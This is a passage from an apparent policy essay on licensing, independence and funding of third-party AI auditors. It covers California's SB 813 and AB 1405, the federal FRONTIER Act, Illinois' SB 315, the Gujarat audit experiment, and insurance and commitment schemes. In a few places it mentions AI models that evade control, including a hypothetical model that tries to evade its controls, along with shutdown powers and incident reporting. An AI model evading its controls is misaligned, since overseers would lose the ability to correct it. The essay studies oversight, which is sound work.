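Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It bars anyone in California from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" after January 1, 2029 without registering with the same agency. According to Mondaq's summary, an auditor registers by listing its services, its certifications, the state laws it audits against and a standard operating procedure that refers to recognized standards. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

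The independence rules match several of the criteria for an impartial certifier. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the developer within the past 12 months. Mondaq describes no similar waiting period for auditors who go to work for the developer.

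Every report must give the audit's scope and objectives, its results with supporting documents, remedies for any deficiencies, and its limitations. It must also record whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, and the auditor must sign and date a statement of compliance. These rules would have improved many of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, but Mondaq's list does not require the report to name who chose and paid the auditor.

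The registry is narrower than its name suggests because it applies only to covered audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53, a California law that Newsom signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a check on whether Northfield obeyed its own 20 percent rule would probably count as a covered audit. Someone who tested N4's hacking ability out of scientific interest probably would not need to register. Registration also does not appear to involve any test of skill.

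Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Industry can still assess itself under these two laws, because they regulate whoever performs an audit but don't require any developer to get one.

That may have been the only politically possible first step. The Assembly committee lists several earlier California bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements before they passed, and another that Newsom vetoed. Business groups had objected that AI auditors had no common standards, credentials or professional discipline. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit. California now has the start of one, so legislators who want mandatory audits will find the business groups'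 objection easier to answer.

### The September order and the November report

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* lists the new deadlines as May 1, 2027 for the IVO criteria, eight months before the date in SB 813, and December 1, 2027 for key work on the registry.

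In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether the state should go further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists four possible changes to state law. Frontier developers would have to embed an IVO on site and have an IVO verify the safety documents they already file with the state. They would also need an emergency shutoff for their models, which an IVO would keep testing, and would have to report incidents in which they lost control of a model, such as the Hugging Face attack. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutoff requirement two years earlier.

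The report's recommendations came on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, summarizes them. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

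Johnson adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the license of one that lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests the state consider assigning auditors to developers. With public standards, revocable licenses and mandatory purchase of verification, California would have most of the elements of a regulatory market.

A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Auditing is an odd thing to tax, since the surcharge makes it more expensive. The surcharge would do little harm if the law fixed how much auditing each developer needs, but it would do more harm if developers could respond by ordering less thorough audits.

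Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report, and she also campaigns for licensed verifiers with Fathom's Andrew Freedman, so the panel's support for her idea is not independent. The recommendations still have to become law. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", which does not include mandatory verification.

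### The FRONTIER Act

The most complete design is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their duties increase with company size.

A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complied. This auditor needs relevant expertise but no license. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

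A developer is "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The auditor would check whether Northfield kept N4 from the general public if N4 solved more than 20 percent of the hacking tasks, while the IVO would assess whether 20 percent was a sensible limit.

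The distinction was less sharp in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to the Assembly committee, one licensed IVO would have checked both compliance and adequacy for every large frontier developer, and CAISI would have issued the licenses. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. The bill gives licensing authority to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

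An applicant for a license must submit a plan that describes its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and way of keeping up with new technology. To grant the license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

Unlike SB 813, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it verified fall short of the required level of safety, unless the verifier shows that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults, but it may also tempt them to recommend every precaution they can think of, so that they can point to the right one later.

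### What the verifier would have to decide

The verifier has to judge whether a developer is "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or a model that evades control could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of each.

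One natural reading is that a model passes if

B > p × L,

where B is its expected benefit in a year, p is the chance of a catastrophe in that year and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose N4 brings $20 billion of benefits a year and might cause a $500 billion disaster. It passes if p is below 4 percent. At 4 percent a year, however, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent.

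Few people would call that acceptable, so the test seems too lenient for a very profitable model. It also doesn't distinguish between the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk. Northfield and its customers would get much of the $20 billion, while the victims of the disaster might never have used N4. A separate limit on the probability of disaster would fix part of this.

Nobody can measure p well enough to apply the test with much confidence. One honest verifier might estimate it at 1 percent and another at 5 percent, and N4 would pass under one estimate and fail under the other. Cotra's warning about the word "auditing" applies here, because the bill requires verifiers to certify a conclusion that the science cannot yet support. The Under Secretary could make the task easier by turning the general test into specific requirements, such as a maximum success rate on a defined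 set of attacks.

### Access, publication and liability

A licensed verifier would have much better access than METR had. The developer would have to promptly provide the staff, systems and unredacted records that the verifier reasonably needs, and any secrecy rules would have to be narrowly tailored. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The verifier would also have to describe any serious limits on its access.

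The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and explain the character and purpose of the redactions. State and federal officials can challenge a redaction as too broad. The verifier's opinion goes to the Under Secretary, but the bill does not require anyone to publish it, so the public might learn of a fault without learning whether the developer's response was adequate.

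Officials can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings. That would let them catch a careless verifier without waiting for a disaster. This would work best if they ordered some of these checks at random.

The liability rules are much weaker. If a licensed verifier misses a danger and a catastrophe follows, people can sue it only over death or serious physical injury, and they must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $5 billion because of the verifier's carelessness would have no claim. This immunity might persuade small nonprofits to apply for a license, but it makes losing the license almost the only penalty for careless work. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would protect small verifiers while still making careless ones pay.

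### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier cannot block a release itself, but the secretary can then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

A first, provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the secretary can issue it without warning if the danger is too urgent to wait. Northfield could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

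This separation is sensible because a private verifier has no public mandate to halt a product worth billions and would hesitate to do so on its own authority. But the bill makes the secretary's order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary is reluctant to hold back a leading American company, the verifier's referral will not lead to a restriction.

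The bill also leaves a gap for risks that are not imminent. Suppose the verifier finds that N4's safeguards are inadequate but no disaster is close. Northfield must respond in writing, and it faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it misrepresents what it has done. The bill does not clearly require Northfield to carry out the remedy, although later rules might. Northfield could release N4 anyway and rely on the public to overlook a redacted report.

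### Federal preemption and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets.

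SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they put duties on auditors but not on developers. The mandatory verification that California's experts want almost certainly would not survive. A state power to shut down a dangerous model might, since it falls outside the three listed areas, but courts would have to decide.

A single national rule would spare developers from paying several verifiers to check the same model against slightly different standards. But a weak federal scheme would displace stronger state ones. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping state duties in force until the federal office has licensed enough verifiers and received their first reports. The ban on state duties in the current text has no such condition.

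The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but it has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its July 23 referral to two House committees as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to take over Energy and Commerce, the main committee. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form the Democrats' AI legislation will take.

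### Illinois, Connecticut and the developers' proposals

Illinois chose to require audits without licensing the auditors. According to the Assembly committee's account of SB 315, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party each year to check their compliance. The audit report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same list of requirements for its annual audit.

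Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no such standards yet. The first few audits may therefore set the standard in practice, and developers will choose who performs them.

Connecticut has a pilot program under SB 5, and Ohio has considered an IVO bill, HB 628. TechNet, an industry group, cited both to the California committee as evidence that developers would face conflicting definitions of good practice. A pilot lets a state learn from a few volunteers before it writes permanent rules, but the companies that volunteer tend to be those with the least to hide.

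Anthropic's position has hardened since 2024, when it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, after years of experiments to find the right standards. In a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes at length, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes. He wanted a qualified third party to test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model failed to meet high safety standards, he wrote, its release "should be blocked or reversed".

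The policy framework Anthropic published with the essay gives the evaluator a narrower job. The developer writes a risk report, and the evaluator publishes a review of the report's evidence, its reasoning and the redactions in its public version. The evaluator must keep trade secrets confidential but may otherwise publish its concerns, including any about how the developer treated it. METR would have had more freedom under these terms than under its agreements with OpenAI. The framework also proposes government or pooled funding and suggests exploring licenses for evaluators.

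OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois' SB 315. Supporting it is a smaller commitment than supporting Amodei's proposal, because the Illinois law lets developers write their own frameworks and doesn't let any auditor or official block a release over a failed audit. OpenAI's support shows that it accepts at least these rules, though it may want stricter ones.

| Scheme | Must a developer hire a verifier? | Who sets the safety standard? | Who could stop a release? |
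|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Nobody; the state sets criteria for auditors | Nobody |
| California's November report | Yes | The state | The state, in an emergency |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer, within the law's requirements | Nobody, through the audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes; the largest need a licensed one | Congress and the Under Secretary; the verifier applies it | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
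| Anthropic's proposals | Yes, above a computing threshold | Government, on the model of aviation | Government, if a model fails |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in where the government sets these thresholds, because it can afford a verifier more easily than a new rival can. A threshold high enough to exempt small companies would remove most of that advantage.

### Can a new federal office do the job?

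The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing rules, and the criteria for when a changed model or framework needs to be reviewed again. After that, the Under Secretary's office must evaluate license applicants' technical plans, read reports on every very large developer at least twice a year, and settle disputes over redactions. The bill funds the register of developers through fees but sets aside no money for licensing verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who has no fixed term to protect them if they refuse a license to a favored applicant.

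Licensing a few verifiers takes fewer people than testing every model, and the bill provides for expert panels to advise on licenses. But officials still need some experience of testing models to judge an applicant's plan. CAISI already has people with that experience. Moving them into the licensing office, or giving CAISI the licensing job as the June draft did, would be a better start than building an office from nothing.

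### Are there enough verifiers?

Only a few dozen organizations in the world do this kind of work, and the bill partly accounts for the shortage. The duty to retain a verifier begins a year after the first one with spare capacity gets its license. If officials took the full 180 days to write the rules, the duty would begin at least a year and a half after the bill became law. A verifier may also subcontract specialized work if it remains responsible for the whole verification, so one license holder could bring together experts in biology, cybersecurity and company governance.

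The trigger is flawed because a single license sets the deadline for every very large developer. If only one or two verifiers had licenses a year later, developers would compete for verifiers instead of the reverse, and the verifiers would have little reason to improve. A trigger based on verifiers' total capacity would be safer.

Money alone won't remove the shortage either. The access described in the bill resembles the third of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, which they considered very difficult in January 2026. Verifiers could start with conclusions they can reach with less access and existing methods, such as whether a developer's test results can be reproduced. The Under Secretary could then require firmer conclusions as the methods improve.

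### Entry barriers and capture

Strict licensing rules keep out bad verifiers, but also small ones that can't afford secure offices, lawyers and a long application. The verifiers that do get licensed may then help write the rules. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. California needs those engineers' knowledge, but they have an obvious interest in which tests the state recognizes. Publishing who proposed each criterion would let outsiders spot the self-serving ones.

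A small market also makes the threat of revocation less credible. If three verifiers each served two developers and one lost its license, two developers would have no verifier. The remaining verifiers might need months to take over, and officials might overlook a serious fault to avoid the disruption. Officials could more easily suspend a verifier's right to take new clients while a second team rechecks its existing work.

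Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. These reports would show whether there were too few verifiers or the industry had too much influence over them, but only after the scheme was running. States could make entry cheaper for smaller organizations by approving them for one kind of test at a time, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest.

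### The focus on catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act and California's November report focus on catastrophic risk. Johnson notes that the report leaves out automated discrimination, job loss and harm to children's safety and mental health. If N4 rejected qualified job applicants because of their race, a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could ignore the discrimination.

The report responds that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to examine other harms later. That is probably true of the rules on conflicts of interest, access and record keeping, which would be much the same for any audit. It is less true of expertise, because someone who can tell whether a model helps build a biological weapon may know very little about employment discrimination.

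One argument for starting with catastrophic risk is that no later compensation can repair such a loss. Victims of discrimination can also complain, and outsiders can sometimes collect data on it, whereas few people outside Northfield could discover that N4 had tried to evade its controls. SB 813's definition of an IVO covers the risks of AI systems generally, not only catastrophic ones, so California could designate specialists in hiring or health care immediately under existing law.

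## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Once auditors are licensed, someone still has to choose one and pay for the audit. Under both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would normally do both, so even an auditor on a flat fee could lose the next contract over unfavorable findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping". They add that an auditor can favor the client unconsciously.

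### What a harsh report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from Northfield and could keep the work for five more years, which makes the client worth $1.5 million. The auditor finds that Northfield broke its own release policy. If it reports this, there is a 50 percent chance that Northfield will replace it. If it signs a clean report, there is a 5 percent chance that someone will find out, and the fine and legal costs would then be $2 million. An auditor that cared only about money would report honestly if

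q × V < d × P,

where q is the chance that a harsh report loses the client, V is the client's value, d is the chance that someone detects a false report and P is the penalty. With these invented numbers, honesty costs $750,000 on average and a false report costs $100,000. To reverse the incentive through the penalty alone, the penalty would have to exceed $15 million.

The table shows the effect of other changes, assuming that the auditor has four such clients, worth $6 million in total, and that a second team always catches a false report when it rechecks one.

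| Change | Average cost of an honest report | Average cost of a false report | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $750,000 | $100,000 | False report |
| A common fund pays, but Northfield still chooses | $750,000 | $100,000 | False report |
| A second team rechecks one report in five | $750,000 | $480,000 | False report |
| A false report also costs the auditor its license | $750,000 | $400,000 | False report |
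| Rechecks and loss of license together | $750,000 | $1,920,000 | Honest report |
| An outside body assigns the auditor | $0 | $100,000 | Honest report |

Changing who pays makes no difference while Northfield can still replace the auditor. Assignment works because the auditor no longer risks losing the work by reporting honestly, so even a small penalty is enough to deter false reports. But an assigned auditor could still take a bribe or hope for a job at Northfield, which is a reason to combine assignment with rechecks.

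Real auditors also have consciences and reputations, which give them reasons to be honest. But other developers might avoid an auditor known for harsh reports, so honesty could cost an auditor more than the table shows.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these changes comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

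Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the regulator. The rules included several protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No audit firm could work for a plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

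The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the rules for a random half of them. Each plant in that half had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings by arriving unannounced and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got about $700.

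The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants to see how honest the ordinary system was. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7 percent of the plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the colleges found 19 percent in that range. The auditors had evidently made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

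The new rules made such false readings about 80 percent less likely, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly about the plants that had not hired them. Screening out dishonest firms would therefore have left most of the problem in place.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, presumably because managers expected the regulator to learn the truth. This result is less solid than the one on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings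 within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where pollution was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because without rechecks an auditor could share its higher fee with the plant and still file a false report, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't assigned. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize that change. Two years may also be too short to reveal problems such as collusion between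 the auditors and the colleges.

The new system cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Bonds and company accounts

Credit rating agencies before 2008 also risked losing clients if they were strict. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help explain how this affected ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that handled business, and that the gap predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

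The reforms were modest given the scale of the failure. In 2008 the major credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment up front, and the Dodd-Frank Act later restricted the other services they could sell. An agency paid up front keeps its fee even if it gives a harsh rating, but the client can still take its next contract elsewhere.

Accounting went through a similar reform after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients and soon went out of business. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a private nonprofit board to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The reform raised both the chance of detecting a bad audit and the penalty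 for it, but companies could still replace a strict auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose standards the government would approve.

The penalties can still be small. The policy analyst Keller Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of $745,000. Even if Northfield's auditor were certain to be caught and fined that amount, it would do slightly better by signing the false report. Scholl adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

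As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

### Would licensed auditors compete on leniency?

Scholl expects licensed AI auditors to repeat the rating agencies' failure, because developers will prefer a fast, cheap audit and an auditor that does more than the government's minimum will lose business. He doubts customers will correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because they could lose the building, but someone who buys an AI system may welcome a light audit if it means more features, since other people would bear much of the risk. Hadfield and Clark would let verifiers penalize a client without giving up its fees, and Scholl points out that Fathom's version of the idea omits this power.

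Supporters reply that a verifier does not decide what counts as safe. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the developer, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate bodies. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by another Fathom author in the Washington Examiner, compares the verifier's work to a crash test, which examines the product itself rather than whether the manufacturer kept its promises.

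The comparison works for narrow tests. If the government specified the hacking tasks, the harness and how to treat stolen flags, nobody should object to a laboratory that ran the tests quickly and cheaply. Scholl's argument is much stronger when the verifier must judge whether a developer's safeguards are "acceptable", as under the FRONTIER Act, because the developer can shop for a lenient verifier. If officials rarely detect leniency, the threat of losing a license will not deter it, as the fourth row of the table shows.

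Scholl also sees a dilemma in the obvious remedy, random assignment, which would stop developers from shopping for an auditor but would also end the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way around this. Its auditors could not compete for plants, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A government could likewise assign AI auditors at random and give better pay or more work to those whose findings a second team confirms. Auditors would then have a reason to improve their tests, though only where the second team can establish whether a finding is correct.

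### Assignment by the state

The most direct remedy is to have officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire them. CalMatters reports that the California governor's expert panel wants the state to consider this. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

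Officials would pick an auditor for N4 from the state's list of licensed organizations. Northfield would apparently still pay, since the panel's proposed surcharge applies to fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The state should therefore set the fee in advance and collect it before the work starts. Otherwise Northfield could pressure its auditor by disputing the bill or paying late.

The weakest point is the officials' discretion. A governor who wants an AI company to stay in California could make sure it gets a lenient auditor, and one who is fighting the company could make sure it gets a harsh one. Drawing names at random would prevent this, but only if the list contains several organizations that can do the audit. For a test of whether N4 helps build biological weapons, there might be only one. The state could publish which auditors it considers qualified for each kind of test,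 draw from those, and give reasons whenever it excludes one from a draw.

### Levies and common funds

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including a fund run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy and payments from business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend any of these options yet because there is little evidence on how well each works. Anthropic favors pooled or government funding in the long run.

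Under a levy, each developer would pay an amount set by a formula, such as a share of its AI spending, and an administrator would pay auditors at fixed rates. The levy could be small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized organizations have only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI. If 300 people cost $400,000 each a year, including computing, the total would be $120 million, or $20 million each for six developers. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for "very large" companies would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, and $20 million is about 0.6 percent of that.

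A common fund protects an auditor from one angry client, but it gives less protection against pressure from the whole industry. If an industry body ran the fund, developers could agree to cut the levy after a year of harsh reports or stop sending work to the auditor who wrote them. The law would have to fix the levy formula and give the money to an administrator that developers do not control. The Gujarat study provides no evidence on this risk, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves and the plants had no say in it.

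### Several funders, none dominant

An auditor could also avoid taking developers' money by raising grants from many foundations and other donors. It would choose what to audit and limit how much it accepted from any one donor. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, asks funders to support independent assurance organizations, especially nonprofits.

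AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, has this kind of funding. Fortune (2026) lists eight funders, including foundations, individuals, Fathom and an insurance business, the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI has also received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. If the eight funders gave equal amounts and nobody else gave anything, each would provide 12.5 percent, which is within the 10 to 15 percent range that worries other professions. Without the actual amounts, readers can't tell whether any funder is dominant.

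Having several funders also does not ensure that their interests differ much. Fathom and the AI insurer, for example, both have reasons to want more audits. The bigger weakness is that a grant does not give the auditor access to N4. Northfield could refuse to admit a grant-funded auditor, or admit it only on terms that discourage criticism. Grants are better suited to developing methods and testing public models, unless a law gives the auditor a right of access.

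### Insurers who bear the loss

The essay in AI Frontiers instead proposes to address the conflict of interest by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Northfield would pay a premium, and the insurer would pay claims if N4 caused harm. The insurer would have good reason to hire and pay a strict auditor, because it would lose money if the auditor missed a danger. Northfield could look for a careless insurer, but that insurer would also have to pay for its mistakes.

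Insurers can also have stronger reasons to prevent harm than their customers do. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a homeowner who fireproofs a house and gets nothing for protecting the neighbors, while a company that insures the whole street benefits from every fireproof house. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* adds that the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. People with links to an AI insurance company wrote the article, so they have an interest in the comparison.

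Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. Drawing on its history, a paper described in Lawfare argues that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in ways that make developers reduce risk. Part of the difficulty, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, was that most companies kept cyberattacks secret, so insurers did not know how often they happened or how much they cost. The first policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Even after insurers had collected their own data, the threats kept changing. To avoid a similar lack of data on AI, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents at NIST.

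Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. A requirement to buy insurance would amount to a ban on operating if no insurer sold it.

The weakest point of having insurers pay for audits is that the possible losses can far exceed their coverage. Suppose N4 has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, and Northfield has $1 billion of coverage. An audit that halved the chance would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year and save everyone combined an average of $2.5 billion a year. The insurer would pay for the audit if it cost $1 million, but not if it cost $10 million. An insurer could also collect premiums for decades and then go bankrupt when a disaster came, which weakens its reason to be careful.

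Several proposals would put more money at stake. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers above a computing threshold to join a government program that charges them according to their risk. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds to investors, who would earn high interest but lose money in a disaster. Investors would at least want accurate information about the risk, whereas a government insurer would face political pressure to keep premiums low for domestic companies and can't go bankrupt in the same way as a private one.

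Certification through insurance has another drawback. An insurer wants to know about N4's faults but has little reason to publish them, because people suing Northfield could use the report to win claims that the insurer would have to pay. The law would need to require at least a published summary, or the public could only guess at the findings from the premium.

### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

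The finding from Gujarat that auditors are more honest about companies that can't replace them probably applies to AI too. Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has this conflict of interest, and METR has acknowledged feeling a similar pressure. It is much harder to predict whether the improvement would be as large for AI.

Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants each year, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than the researchers could use. Frontier AI has far fewer auditors. Connecticut's pilot program, for example, may approve at most five verifiers, and after excluding those with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise, officials might have nobody left to draw at random. The rating agencies are a closer match in this respect, since a few agencies dealt repeatedly with a few large banks. Their record suggests that a concentrated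 market with weak oversight can go badly wrong. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in such markets have more reputation to protect, but they doubt that this is enough without a regulator.

Accuracy was also easier to judge in Gujarat. The colleges could use the same equipment as the auditors and return within a couple of weeks. A second team could rerun N4 on the 200 hacking tasks, provided Northfield kept the same version available. But a rerun could not settle whether Northfield's safeguards are adequate, so accuracy bonuses would suit only test results and counts of missed faults. If officials also paid bonuses for broad judgments, they might just reward auditors for agreeing with the second team.

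An AI auditor also needs more time to learn how a company works than someone who measures wastewater does. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits, such as those of company accounts. A single three-year term that Northfield could neither end early nor renew would give its auditor time to learn without making the auditor depend on being rehired.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because plants had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off utilities to about 10 percent of them in the year before the experiment. By contrast, Illinois' SB 315 gives nobody the power to block a release over a bad audit. Better incentives for auditors might therefore give Illinois more accurate reports without making developers' models much safer.

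We would learn little from a trial that randomized whole developers, because there are too few of them. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to choose three for assigned auditors. If the choice of auditor made no difference, all three assigned auditors would still report more faults than any of the auditors hired by the other developers one time in 20. California could instead randomize individual evaluations, assigning the auditor for some and letting the developer choose for the rest. A second team, unaware of who had chosen each auditor, could recheck a sample of both kinds of evaluation and count the faults that each group of auditors had missed.

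## Can a result be checked without trusting the certifier?

A second team that rechecks an auditor's work can also be careless or dishonest, so someone would have to recheck that team too. Cryptography and secure hardware can avoid this problem for part of the work, because they let outsiders check a test run without trusting whoever ran it.

### Fixing the model and the test in advance

The simplest tool is a commitment, which is made by publishing a file's hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one digit in an answer key changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. Before a test, Northfield could publish the hash of N4's weights, and a laboratory could publish the hash of its tasks, answer keys and scoring code. Anyone who later receives the files can hash them and check that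 the results match the published hashes.

Short secrets need an extra step. If the laboratory hashed only a yes-or-no answer, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which matched the published hash. To prevent this, the laboratory would choose a long random number r, publish H(answer, r), and reveal the answer and r later.

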